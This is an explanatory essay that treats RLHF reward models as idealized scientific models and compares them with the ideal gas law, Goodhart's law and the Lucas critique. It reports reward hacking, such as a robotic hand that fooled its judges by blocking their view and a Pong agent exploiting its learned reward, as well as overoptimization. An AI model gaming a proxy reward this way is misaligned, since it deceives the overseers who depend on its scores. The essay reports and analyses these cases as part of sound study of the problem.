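# Reward models as idealized scientific models of human preference

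## What a reward model is, and what it means for a model to be idealized

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a number to an AI system's output, such as a chatbot's answer or a robot's movement. Engineers train it on human judgments about which outputs are better, then train the AI system to produce outputs that score highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where they taught a simulated robot to do backflips using 900 human comparisons of short video clips, collected in under an hour. ChatGPT later made the method famous. RLHF exists because many goals are hard to write down. Nobody has a formula for a good backflip or a good summary, but most people can say which of two is better.

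*Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) contrasts two uses of the word "model". A natural scientist's model is a simplified representation of a phenomenon, like the ideal gas or Bohr's atom. A machine learning model is usually a flexible function that engineers adjust until it fits data. Scientists have long relied on models they know to be false, and they can often say how inaccurate those models are and under which conditions. Reward models also rest on assumptions their designers know to be false, which raises the question of whether it is reasonable to rely on them in the same way.

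### From comparisons to a trained policy

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. They began with a model that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries. In reinforcement learning, such a model is called a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for any given input.

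The team then collected comparisons. For each post they gathered summaries from the current policy, the starting policy, the original human author and some simpler systems, and paid labellers to pick the better of two. The released dataset holds 64,832 of these choices. Asking for comparisons rather than marks out of ten was practical, since Christiano and colleagues had found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores.

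To build the scoring network, the team took a copy of the summarizing model and added a final layer that outputs a single number, the score. Because only people's choices are observed, not the scores behind them, training relies on a choice rule to connect the two. A choice rule is an assumed formula for how likely a person is to prefer one output to another, given the score of each. Under the most common one, Bradley–Terry, the probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities, so the team fixed the zero point by setting the average score of the human-written summaries to 0.

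Last, the policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. The quantity it maximizes is the score minus a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here x is the post, y the summary and r the reward model's score, while π(y|x) and π₀(y|x) are the probabilities that the policy in training and the starting policy give to that summary. The logarithm, averaged over everything the trained policy writes, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with logarithms to base 2. If the starting policy had one chance in a thousand of writing a summary and the trained policy always writes it, the KL divergence is the logarithm of 1,000, which is about 6.9 nats or 10 bits. The constant β sets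 how heavily the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting policy.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it stops the policy from learning to write things too different from what the reward model saw in training. The second reason implies that the reward model's score may be worthless on text very different from its training data.

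Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, but they solve the same optimization problem and make the same assumptions about how people choose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF as now one part of a larger training process, which also includes training on problems, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Learned preference models are still used for qualities that no program can check, such as tone and helpfulness.

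### Target, idealization and range of validity

Philosophers of science call the part of the world that a model represents its target. The target of Bohr's model, for example, is the atom. A reward model's target is less obvious. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that were good by their own judgment, and hired labellers because they could not make all the comparisons themselves. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. So even on a modest task with a hands-on team, the preference that the network was supposed to learn was not sharply defined.

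What people approve of can also differ from what is good. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The people judging it saw only flat images, and the hand learned to place itself between them and the object, which looked the same to them as reaching for it. Researchers call the score being optimized the proxy reward and the quantity it is meant to represent the true reward. The hand earned a high proxy reward but no true reward.

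Idealization is often confused with abstraction and approximation. Suppose a physicist is describing a dropped ball. Leaving out the ball's colour is an abstraction, which omits something without saying anything false. Saying that the ball is moving at roughly five metres per second after half a second is an approximation, an inexact description of the real ball. Treating the ball as though it fell through a vacuum is an idealization, because the physicist knows there is air in the room and deliberately assumes it away to make the calculation easier. Putting the air back into the calculation is called de-idealization.

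Authors use the term "idealization" differently. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Models in Science*, Roman Frigg and Stephan Hartmann count any deliberate simplification or distortion as an idealization, and they report a dispute over whether abstractions may say something false. In *Approximation and Idealization*, Norton (2012) distinguishes the two by what a statement refers to. An approximation refers only to the target, while an idealization introduces a second system, here an imaginary ball in a vacuum, whose properties stand in for those of the real one. Whether the stand-in works depends on the question. In Norton's example, a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block if you want to know how blocks stack, but not if you want to know how they float.

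Norton's example of a falling ball also shows when an idealization is accurate enough to use. If air resistance is weak and proportional to speed, with friction coefficient k, the ball's speed after time t is (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. In a vacuum it is gt. Early in the fall, the vacuum formula overestimates the speed by a fraction of about kt/2, so the error stays below 10% until t reaches about 0.2/k. After that the error keeps growing, because the real ball's speed levels off at g/k while the speed in a vacuum keeps increasing.

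That early stretch is the model's range of validity, meaning the conditions under which its errors are known to be small enough for a given use. The range is narrower for uses that require more accuracy, and Norton notes that a 10% error can be a good match in one context and egregious in another. The errors are known because physicists have a better theory that accounts for the air, so they can work out where the vacuum assumption fails without dropping balls from every height.

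### The choice rule and the network

A reward model can be wrong in its choice rule or in its trained network, and these are very different kinds of wrong.

Designers pick the choice rule knowing that it is false. Casper and colleagues describe the standard formal account, which assumes a human whose desires are consistent with some reward function, but they also say that the framework "fails to reflect reality" in several ways. Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry formula a useful approximation of human preferences. In Norton's terms, the formula looks more like an idealization, since it describes an imaginary chooser who has a hidden score for every possible output and reports the comparison with some noise. That reading is an inference from comparing the two literatures.

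The 2017 work on backflips contains a small de-idealization of this kind. Under the plain formula, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the gap in reward grows, but real people make some mistakes however obvious the question is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The revised formula is still false, because people don't answer at random at a fixed rate, but the designers could identify a specific false assumption and replace it with a better one. They also noted a second assumption but kept it. Their formula adds up reward over the length of a clip, which treats the person as indifferent to when things happen in it.

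The damage a false choice rule does depends on the rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports theoretical work by Skalse and Abate on learning rewards from observed behaviour, which found that methods that assume people act optimally are not robust to any departure from that assumption. Methods that assume people choose better options with exponentially higher probability, the family that includes Bradley–Terry, tolerate quite a range of departures. In practice, changing the rule still alters how well the learned reward is aligned, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows.

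The network also makes errors that nobody chose. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to make small edits that improved a summary, then checked whether the reward model preferred the edited version. When the edits also made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model tested did so only 62.6% of the time. The network was biased towards length, even though the team had tried to limit the influence of length by restricting the dataset to posts whose human-written summaries ran between 24 and 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

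Philosophers disagree about whether machine learning models count as idealized models. Sullivan argues in *Do ML models represent their targets?* that machine learning models used in science work like toy models, which are extremely simple and heavily distorted but still help scientists learn. The idealizations Sullivan lists include choices of architecture and data, as well as distortions that emerge during training or when someone applies the model to unfamiliar data. Kieval replies in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that people who use a toy model interpret its parts as standing for parts of the target, and that nobody does this with the millions of weights in a generic network.

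Both are writing about models in science, such as a classifier for skin cancer, so applying their dispute to reward models takes an extra step. If the dispute does carry over, Kieval has the stronger argument about the network. The choice rule is an idealization in the ordinary sense, but the length bias is an error, because nobody deliberately assumed it and nobody can replace it with a more accurate assumption until someone has found it.

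Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, take a more deflationary view, describing reward models as targets for optimization rather than accurate representations of human values. They also say the method assumes that preferences exist, that they can all be quantified, and that a higher score corresponds to better behaviour. Treating a reward model only as a target still requires the last assumption, because the optimizer acts only on the score.

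### Scores for outputs that nobody judged

Christiano and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the network's errors from human error. They trained agents to play Atari games, and in one variant they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. The comparisons came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so human error played no part. On Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. The researchers explain that as the agent's play changed, so did the situations it met, while the reward model had captured only part of the true reward.

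This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. A reward model can still perform well under distribution shift. The one trained on Reddit posts agreed with labellers on 66.5% of comparisons between summaries of news articles, nearly the same as the 66.9% agreement among labellers. But nobody had selected those summaries for their high scores. During policy training, the scores determine which new outputs appear, which favours outputs that the reward model overrates. Suppose a thousand summaries are equally good and their scores carry random errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The summary with the top score will then be overrated by about 3.2 points. Policy training is a far larger search, and it exploits systematic errors such as the length bias as readily as random ones. The result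 can be overoptimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

Engineers have two standard defences. One is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues concluded from their work on Pong. This works only while people can still judge what the policy produces, and Casper and colleagues cite a study in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. The other is the KL penalty, which measures distance from the starting policy in nats. That distance can't be converted into an amount of error in the score, so two policies equally far from the start could differ greatly in how badly the reward model misjudges them.

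Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that "it's unclear how much one can optimize against the reward model" before its evaluations become useless. The physicist with the ball can use a theory of air resistance to work out when the vacuum assumption fails. Developers of reward models have no comparable theory of human preference, and they have mostly tested their models on the sort of outputs that people had already judged. Optimization pushes the policy towards outputs unlike those, and it is unclear what, if anything, could justify trusting the reward model's scores for them.

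## The ideal gas law: relying on a model known to be false

Physicists can say in detail how far to trust the ideal gas law, even though it is false. The law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure P, volume V and absolute temperature T to the amount of gas n, counted in moles (a mole is about 6 × 10²³ molecules). R is a constant. The law would be exactly true of a gas whose molecules took up no room and exerted no forces on one another, but no such gas exists.

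In 1873 the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals de-idealized both assumptions:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The constant b represents the room that the molecules take up, and a represents the strength of the attraction between them. Both vary by gas. For carbon dioxide, a is about 3.59 L² atm/mol² and b is about 0.0427 L/mol. For one mole, the equation rearranges to P = RT/(V − b) − a/V², with a separate correction for each false assumption. At 300 K (27 °C), the pressures in atmospheres are as follows.

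| Volume of one mole | Ideal law | Correction for molecular size | Correction for attraction | Van der Waals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6 L | 1.0007 | +0.0017 | −0.0059 | 0.9965 |
| 1 L | 24.62 | +1.10 | −3.59 | 22.13 |
| 0.1 L | 246.2 | +183.4 | −359.0 | 70.6 |

Gas molecules take up room, which leaves them less space to move in, so they hit the walls more often and the pressure rises. They also attract one another, which holds back molecules about to hit a wall and lowers the pressure. Attraction has the larger effect in all three rows, so the ideal law overestimates the pressure. Its result is about 0.4% too high at 24.6 litres, where the gas is near normal air pressure, 11% too high at 1 litre, and 3.5 times the van der Waals figure at 0.1 litres.

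### What the correction reveals

For a thin gas, the ideal law overestimates the pressure by a fraction of roughly (a/RT − b)/V. For carbon dioxide at 300 K, this fraction is 0.103/V, with V in litres per mole, so we can calculate where the law is accurate enough for a given purpose. An engineer who can tolerate a 1% error can use it down to about 10 litres per mole (2.4 atmospheres), and one who can tolerate 10% can use it down to about 1.1 litres per mole (20 atmospheres).

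Textbooks are less careful about the law's limits. Jones (2013), in *Don't Blame the Idealizations*, found one textbook that limits the law to low densities, another that calls it valid for any pressure, volume and temperature, and a third that mentions pressures up to about one atmosphere near room temperature. Jones also quotes the physicist Fritz Rohrlich, who considered an equation in physics "strictly meaningless" until its domain of validity is known.

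The two corrections have opposite signs, so making only one of them can worsen the prediction. At 1 litre, correcting for molecular size alone raises the prediction from 24.6 to 25.7 atmospheres, further from the fully corrected 22.1. At 0.1 litres, correcting for attraction alone gives a pressure of −113 atmospheres, which makes no sense for a gas. At about 0.060 litres the two equations agree because the corrections, each about 985 atmospheres, cancel. Someone who tested the ideal law only at that volume would find no error, but the law's predictions would be badly wrong once the gas was compressed a little more.

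These figures compare one model with another, and the van der Waals equation is also false. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) points out that it treats molecules as featureless hard spheres and has well-known quantitative errors, so nobody should take the 0.060 litres literally. Luo and Chua still consider it more realistic than the ideal gas law, partly because it predicts that gases turn into liquids, which the ideal law can't do. According to the equation, carbon dioxide can liquefy below 8a/(27Rb), or about 304 K. At 300 K and 0.1 litres per mole, it is no longer all gas.

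### Removing the falsehood

Philosophers disagree about why relying on a law like this is reasonable. Doyle, Egan and colleagues describe the ideal gas law as arguably the front line of a wider debate over whether understanding requires truth. Applying these philosophers' views to reward models is again an inference. Their disagreement matters most when someone uses a model under conditions where it hasn't been tested. Suppose an engineer has checked the ideal gas law on carbon dioxide only near atmospheric pressure, and now needs to predict the pressure in a cylinder that holds one mole per litre.

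Ernan McMullin answered in 1985 that scientists can later remove the falsehood. In what he called Galilean idealization, they simplify a problem to make a calculation possible, then gradually add the complications back. If the improved model stays close to the original under the right conditions, the original's success was no accident. Luo and Chua retell McMullin's example of Bohr's atom, which ignored relativity. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity, which accounted for fine details of hydrogen's spectrum, and the new model reduced to Bohr's when the electron moved much slower than light. On this view, the engineer can use the ideal law for the cylinder if the correction is available and an 11% error is tolerable. Without a correction, the engineer can only hope that somebody will find one.

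Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, doubt that scientists can reverse the process like this. Modellers rarely start with a complete description and remove factors from it. The factors they left out may be too many to list, or may depend on one another, so that adding one back changes the rest of the model. The ideal gas law has a mild version of this problem, since adding molecular size alone makes the prediction worse.

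Luo and Chua reply that scientists don't need a complete account of a system to check a model of it. A less false model is enough, within a stated range. This works well for gases, but it doesn't help when no less false model is available, and Luo and Chua admit that such corrections often arrive long after scientists first needed a justification. They therefore describe a fallback they call measurement de-idealization, in which scientists compare a model's predictions with measurements as they refine it. If the gap between the two holds steady across many settings, scientists can treat it as a bound on the error.

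The engineer could try something similar with a pressure gauge. If carbon dioxide followed the van der Waals equation, the pressure predicted by the ideal law would be 0.4% too high at 24.6 litres per mole, 1% at 10 litres and 2.1% at 5 litres, so the error grows roughly in inverse proportion to the volume. Extending that trend to 1 litre gives an error of about 10%, close to the 11% in the table, but extending it to 0.1 litres gives about 100%, while the table's figures imply about 250%. The trend therefore holds for some distance below 5 litres, but the readings at 5 litres and above don't show where it fails.

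Michael Weisberg treats Galilean idealization as one of three kinds, and Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, say that each has its own justification. Minimalist idealization keeps only the core causes of a phenomenon, with no plan to add the others. Multiple-models idealization keeps several models with conflicting assumptions, because no single model serves every aim. The engineer would need a correction term if the idealization is Galilean, evidence that the same core causes still dominate in the cylinder if it is minimalist, or another model for dense gas if it is the multiple-models kind.

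However, the same assumption can belong to more than one of Weisberg's three kinds of idealization. "No forces between molecules" is Galilean for a physicist who plans to add the forces later and minimalist for one who doesn't, and the pressure in the cylinder is the same either way. Weisberg could fairly answer that the three kinds classify justifications, so a user can use them to decide what evidence to ask for, though they don't supply that evidence.

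### Leaving out what makes no difference

Boyle's law holds that a gas's pressure times its volume stays constant at a fixed temperature. Theorists often explain it by assuming that gas molecules never collide with one another, although they do. On Michael Strevens's account, quoted in Rice's *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* (2018), the role of such false assumptions is to point to the parts of the world that make no difference to the thing explained. Assuming that there are no collisions is a way of asserting that collisions don't matter to Boyle's law.

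The blog post *Idealisations in Economics*, which draws on Strevens, notes that a factor can affect a quantity's exact value without affecting its rough value. For example, attraction between carbon dioxide molecules lowers the pressure by only about 0.6% near atmospheric pressure. At 1 litre per mole, it lowers the pressure by nearly 15% of the ideal value, and at 0.1 litres per mole the correction is larger than the whole ideal pressure. On Strevens's view, then, the engineer can use the law only where the omitted factors still make no difference at the precision needed, and a test at one atmosphere can't establish that for the cylinder. The engineer also has to know how the effect of attraction grows as the gas gets denser.

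Rice objects that modellers usually make their false assumptions before they know which features are irrelevant, so irrelevance can't have been their reason for making them. A defender of Strevens can reply that the reason for making an assumption differs from the reason for trusting it afterwards. That seems right, but the user of a new model still has no assurance that its false assumptions are safe to rely on until somebody finds out which features matter.

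In *Idealization and Many Aims*, Potochnik argues that scientists may permanently idealize away even causes that do make a difference. The world has more causes than people can keep track of, so simple patterns are valuable. The ideal gas law describes one such pattern, with a limited scope and some exceptions. In Potochnik's example of a can of hairspray in a hot car, the ideal gas law explains why the pressure in the can rises, and the greenhouse effect explains why the car heats up. Which pattern matters depends on the question. A false assumption is acceptable if its departure from the truth doesn't matter to its role in the model or to the model's purpose.

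A pattern can hold even where the law's numerical predictions are wrong. At 0.1 litres per mole, the ideal gas law gives a pressure 3.5 times too high, but it still correctly predicts that heating a sealed container raises the pressure. It predicts a rise of 0.82 atmospheres per degree, while the van der Waals equation predicts 1.43. So Potochnik could allow the engineer to rely on the predicted direction of change even where the predicted pressure is useless, provided that the conditions fall within the pattern's scope.

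This leaves the question of how to find the model's scope. Luo and Chua quote Potochnik's claim, in an earlier book, that scientists put little effort into eliminating idealizations, "or even on controlling their influence." They think this is true only of a very demanding kind of check, which shows that every omitted factor is unimportant. Physicists do make more modest checks, and Luo and Chua think it too quick to give those up. Zamora Bonilla, in *Models, representation, and idealization*, disputes Potochnik's further claim that science aims at understanding rather than truth. A research team that buys a cheap calculator that makes more mistakes hasn't stopped caring about accuracy. Potochnik can answer that a pattern gives understanding only if the phenomenon really embodies it. Someone therefore has to check whether the pattern does in fact hold in the engineer's cylinder.

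### Distortions that run through the whole model

So far, each of the gas's false assumptions could be isolated and given its own constant. Rice argues that this isn't possible in many of the best scientific models. One example is the lattice gas, a computer model in which point particles hop between the nodes of a hexagonal grid and can move in only six directions. Real fluids don't move this way, but the model reproduces many of their large-scale flows. In an example from biology, researchers wanted to explain why eider ducks dive most when the currents make diving least profitable. Their model used the net energy a duck gains as a proxy for evolutionary fitness. Models of this type also typically assume an infinite population and offspring identical to their parents. The duck model predicted the diving well, although Rice says it distorts the process of natural selection that it is supposed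 to describe. Rice concludes that we can't separate what the accurate parts of such models contribute from what the false parts contribute.

Universality often justifies using such models. It means that systems made of very different things can show the same large-scale behaviour. Rice describes a study of meltwater ponds on Arctic sea ice. Across hundreds of thousands of observed and modelled ponds, outlines changed from simple to highly convoluted once the area passed about 100 square metres. This pattern let the researchers use mathematics from the physics of phase transitions without modelling how each pond melts.

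Universality can support extrapolation even to systems with quite different parts, but only for the behaviour that the systems share. It could justify using a lattice gas to study how fluids flow, but not to predict the pressure in the engineer's cylinder. The new system must also belong to the same class, which researchers established for Rice's ponds by measuring a great many of them.

Luo and Chua accept that some assumptions are too entangled to correct one by one, but they dispute one of Rice's main examples. Physicists often explain phase transitions by assuming infinitely many molecules. Rice considers this assumption essential to the explanation, but Luo and Chua cite work showing that a large finite number is enough. Rice could still claim that many models are distorted throughout, even if some aren't. The ideal gas law isn't distorted throughout, because each false assumption has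 its own term in the corrected equation. But its cancelling errors support a weaker version of Rice's point, that nobody can judge how harmful one false assumption is without knowing the effects of the others.

### Adequacy for a purpose

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that a model should be tested for whether it is adequate for a purpose. Testing whether a model like the ideal gas law is true is pointless, since everyone knows it is false, and a run of good predictions shouldn't raise confidence in it for every use. In Parker's main definition, a model is adequate for a purpose in a given type of use if using it in that way is very likely to achieve the purpose. The type of use includes who the users are, what method they follow and the circumstances they work in. Parker imagines a model that predicts whether the sea will rise to hazardous levels at points on the US coast during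 a hurricane. It may be adequate for trained forecasters who follow their usual method in a climate like today's, but that is little evidence that it would be adequate for other users, methods or climates.

Whether the ideal gas law's error does harm depends on what the engineer uses the law for. The law works well for checking whether the cylinder will hold at 300 K, because it overestimates the pressure and so errs on the safe side. But if the engineer uses the gauge reading to work out how much gas is inside, the same error makes the estimate too low. At 22.1 atmospheres, the ideal law gives 0.90 moles in a one-litre cylinder, while the van der Waals equation gives a full mole.

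When a model hasn't been tested under the conditions where it will be used, Parker recommends indirect tests, which carry more weight the more closely they resemble the intended use. For example, scientists can test a model of how radioactive material drifts without waiting for a nuclear accident, by using other materials in other places. But if those places are flat and the land around the reactor is hilly, success there gives only weak support for using the model near the reactor. Parker concedes that it can be hard to say how much a success in one setting counts in another.

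Joel Katzav has argued that this makes the view unhelpful for climate models, since evaluators often can't tell whether a model is adequate for predicting long-term change within stated margins. Parker replies that they can ask whether it is adequate for an easier purpose, such as showing what might happen, and that if they are still unsure, the uncertainty is real and not a flaw in the view. The reply is convincing, but it means that users who follow the view may often have to wait or settle for an easier purpose.

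Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses a case from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a poor tool for evaluating data when the people who produce the data are not the people who use them. Parker's definition already covers the user and the method, so a new user can in principle judge adequacy. But to do so, the user must know how someone else made the data, and a developer who trains a reward model on another team's released comparisons may not know this.

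### What a user would need to know

The engineer at the cylinder is well placed under nearly all of these accounts, for three reasons that don't depend on which is right.

The engineer knows that attraction between molecules causes the overestimate, and therefore that anything that packs the molecules closer will strengthen the effect, even in conditions nobody has tried. Knuuttila and Morgan report that the philosopher Lawrence Sklar calls such cases controllable idealizations, meaning that scientists can use a background theory to work out how and by how much the idealized result will depart from the real one.

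The engineer also knows the direction of the error and when it reverses. Heating makes attraction between molecules matter less. At 0.1 litres per mole, the two equations cross at about 590 K, and above that the ideal law predicts too low a pressure. At 1,000 K, which a building fire can reach, it predicts 821 atmospheres, while the van der Waals equation gives 1,073. An engineer who had concluded from room-temperature tests that the law always overestimates pressure, and is therefore safe to use, would underestimate the pressure in a fire, when safety matters most.

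Finally, the engineer can detect the error with a pressure gauge, which doesn't depend on the ideal gas law. The gas also doesn't change its behaviour when someone relies on a model of it, whereas people sometimes change theirs.

Developers of reward models usually lack at least one of these. They had all three for the summarizing model's bias towards length, but only after researchers had thought to test for it. For errors that nobody has thought of, developers can expect the score to be too high in the outputs that training favours, but they can't work out in advance which outputs will be affected because they don't know the source. Their closest equivalent to a gauge is more human judgment, where people can still give it.

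## Monetary policy and climate forecasts: using a model beyond its data

In the 1970s several central banks tried to control inflation by controlling the amount of money in the economy. They had reason to think this would work, since in past data the amount of money had moved fairly predictably with incomes and interest rates. Britain adopted a new approach to managing money in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, first presented the paper at a conference in Sydney in 1975.

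*Goodhart's Law* (2018) reproduces Goodhart's recollection of how the law originated. An oil shock, a property boom and bust, and sharply varying interest rates were bound to loosen the old relationships somewhat. But Goodhart was surprised that the worst breakdowns seemed to occur in the measures that the authorities had chosen as targets. This prompted Goodhart's remark, meant as a joke, that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Economists now call this Goodhart's law.

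The observation doesn't prove that targeting caused the breakdowns. Officials presumably chose measures with good records, which were partly luck and would have worsened anyway. But targeting could plausibly have contributed, because when a government restricts one kind of deposit, banks can attract the same money with another kind that the official measure doesn't count. A University of Cambridge page on the law quotes an encyclopaedia's explanation that financial institutions can "easily devise new types of financial assets". Banks can do this even when the public doesn't know about the target, because they can respond to the controls used to meet it. According to *The 1981 Budget*, Britain had monetary targets of various kinds from the late 1960s, some known only to a handful of politicians and officials.

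The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later restated the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's version is better known, but Goodhart's is more useful here because it concerns the relationship between a measure and something else, and anyone acting on a model relies on that relationship.

### The Lucas critique

Lucas raised a similar worry in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists of the time forecast the economy with equations whose coefficients they had fitted to past data. To evaluate a new policy, they put it into the equations and ran them forward. Lucas objected that the equations summarize people's decisions, which depend partly on what people expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the coefficients.

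Lucas's objection applies even if economists have estimated every coefficient perfectly, because the true coefficients change when the policy does. More data from before the policy change can't fix this, and neither can a good forecasting record, which Lucas granted the models had.

Lucas's own example concerns inflation and output. A seller who sees the price of their product rise can't tell at once whether demand for it has grown or all prices are going up. Only the former is a reason to produce more. Averaged over all sellers, this gives

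output gap = θβ × (inflation − expected inflation)

where the output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. The constant β measures how strongly sellers respond when they think their own product has become more valuable, and θ is the share of a surprise price rise that they put down to their own market. Lucas derives θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ is the typical size of price differences between markets and σ is the typical size of surprises in the general price level.

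Suppose β is 1, τ is 2 points and σ is 1 point, so that θβ is 0.8. Inflation has averaged 2% for decades, and everyone expects 2%. An economist who plots output against inflation will find the line

output gap = 0.8 × (inflation − 2)

and it will fit perfectly. On this evidence the government raises inflation to 7% for good, hoping to keep output 4% above normal. If people close half the gap between expected and actual inflation each year, the results are as follows.

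| Year | Inflation | Expected inflation | Output gap on the fitted line | Actual output gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 7% | 4.5% | 4% | 2% |
| 3 | 7% | 5.75% | 4% | 1% |
| 4 | 7% | 6.4% | 4% | 0.5% |

The gain in output disappears, but the higher inflation remains. If the government then returns to 2% after people have come to expect 7%, output falls 4% below normal in the first year. The first year of the policy is the most misleading part of the table, because a one-year trial would have matched the fitted line exactly. If the government had announced the policy in advance and people had believed it, there would have been no gain even in year 1.

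So far only the position of the line has moved, and the slope is still 0.8. A government that tries to stay ahead of expectations by making inflation erratic will change the slope too. If σ rises from 1 point to 4, sellers attribute most price rises to general inflation, and the slope falls to 0.2.

Economists had used their existing models to simulate permanent inflation and test whether it brings a permanent gain in output, and the models implied that it does. Lucas showed why those tests could not answer the question. Suppose half of each year's inflation had carried over into the next. Then the fitted coefficients on this year's and last year's inflation would add up to 0.4, which looks like a lasting gain of 0.4% of output for every extra point of inflation, even though the true lasting gain is zero.

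The error can also be an underestimate. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much a tax credit would encourage firms to invest, implicitly assuming that firms expected it to last. But firms rush to use a credit they expect to disappear. Lucas calculated that a credit typically off for five years and on for one would have about 4.5 times the effect of a permanent one, though a more realistic treatment of delays would lower the figure somewhat.

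### Modelling what stays the same

Lucas's remedy was to find quantities that don't change with policy and derive the rest from them. In the example, β depends on technology and tastes, such as how easily firms can store goods and how willing people are to work more now and less later. Lucas expected β to be fairly stable and saw no reason for τ to vary with policy. An economist who knows β and τ can calculate the slope for a policy that nobody has tried, much as the engineer with the van der Waals constants can calculate a pressure that nobody has measured.

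The remedy works only for policies that follow a rule people understand. Lucas thought that no conceivable model could predict the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions, and concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* describes an early attempt to apply the remedy to two existing models of the US economy by letting people's expectations adjust to each simulated policy.

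Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, credits Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon with showing that the remedy is itself open to the Lucas critique. An economist who compares two policy rules usually treats the switch between them as a complete surprise, but people who think ahead would have given the switch some probability beforehand, and that would already have affected the old data. Some Keynesian economists also doubted that the critique mattered much in practice, and mostly looked for other causes of the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. Moos (2016), in *The Transvaluation of the Theory of Economic Policy*, explores a different complaint, that the critique undermined economists' belief that policy can achieve much.

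The critics are right that Lucas only replaced the assumption of a fixed slope with the assumption of fixed tastes and technology. That is still progress, because economists can check whether an estimate of β holds across several changes of policy. His remedy is harder to apply to reward models, which none of these economists discuss. Lucas could hold people's tastes fixed while working out their behaviour, but a reward model is meant to represent those tastes, and an AI system that people use every day may change them.

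The philosopher Nancy Cartwright would not expect tastes and technology to be fixed everywhere either. Cartwright argues in *The Dappled World* (1999) that the regularities scientists describe mostly hold inside "nomological machines", which are stable arrangements of parts shielded from outside interference. The solar system is a rare natural example, and people have to build most of the others. Prediction is much harder outside them. Cartwright borrows Otto Neurath's example of a banknote blowing around a city square, and says that mechanics has no model that predicts where it will land.

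Anyone who wants to rely on a regularity needs to know what was shielding it from interference, even if, as a physicist can reply, the same laws govern the banknote and the calculation is merely too difficult. The link between money and incomes depended on which accounts banks offered and on nobody having a reason to get round the official measure of money. A central bank gives people such a reason when it targets that measure.

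### Small errors that grow

A model can also fail outside its data even when its target stays the same. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, imagine a pond of fish that breed once a week. Let x be the fish population as a fraction of the most the pond can hold, and let u = x(1 − x). A student predicts next week's population as 4u, the logistic map. The true value is 3.92u + 0.32u². Over a single week, the two results never differ by more than 0.005, so the student's model looks excellent.

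The student then uses it to forecast several weeks ahead, feeding each prediction back in to get the next. Starting from a population of 0.3, the forecast is off by 0.003 after one week, 0.025 after six, 0.10 after eight and 0.74 after eleven.

Some of this is familiar from chaos, in which tiny errors in the starting measurement grow quickly. Forecasters deal with chaos by starting from many slightly different measurements and reporting how likely each outcome is. Frigg and colleagues gave the student 1,024 starting points and compared the resulting probabilities with those from the true equation. The two sets agreed well after two and four weeks, but hardly overlapped after eight. The researchers then repeated the test from 2,048 different starting situations, and the student's eight-week probabilities were about right in only a quarter of them. Frigg and colleagues call this structural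 model error because it comes from the form of the equation, so better measurements of the pond wouldn't remove it.

Even the four-week probabilities were not good enough to bet on. Frigg and colleagues had the student open a casino with £1 million and offer odds based on them. The gamblers followed simple rules and knew nothing that the casino didn't, yet the casino went bankrupt within 40 rounds in all 2,048 runs. It did much better when the student capped payouts at five times the stake, however unlikely the event was according to the model.

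How far this generalizes is disputed. Frigg and colleagues appeal to structural stability, a property of systems whose overall pattern of behaviour survives any small enough change to their equations. Stephen Smale proved in 1966 that some systems can't be approximated by structurally stable ones. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who makes predictions with a nonlinear model should have to show that it is structurally stable, though they admit that parts of their general argument are plausible but unproven.

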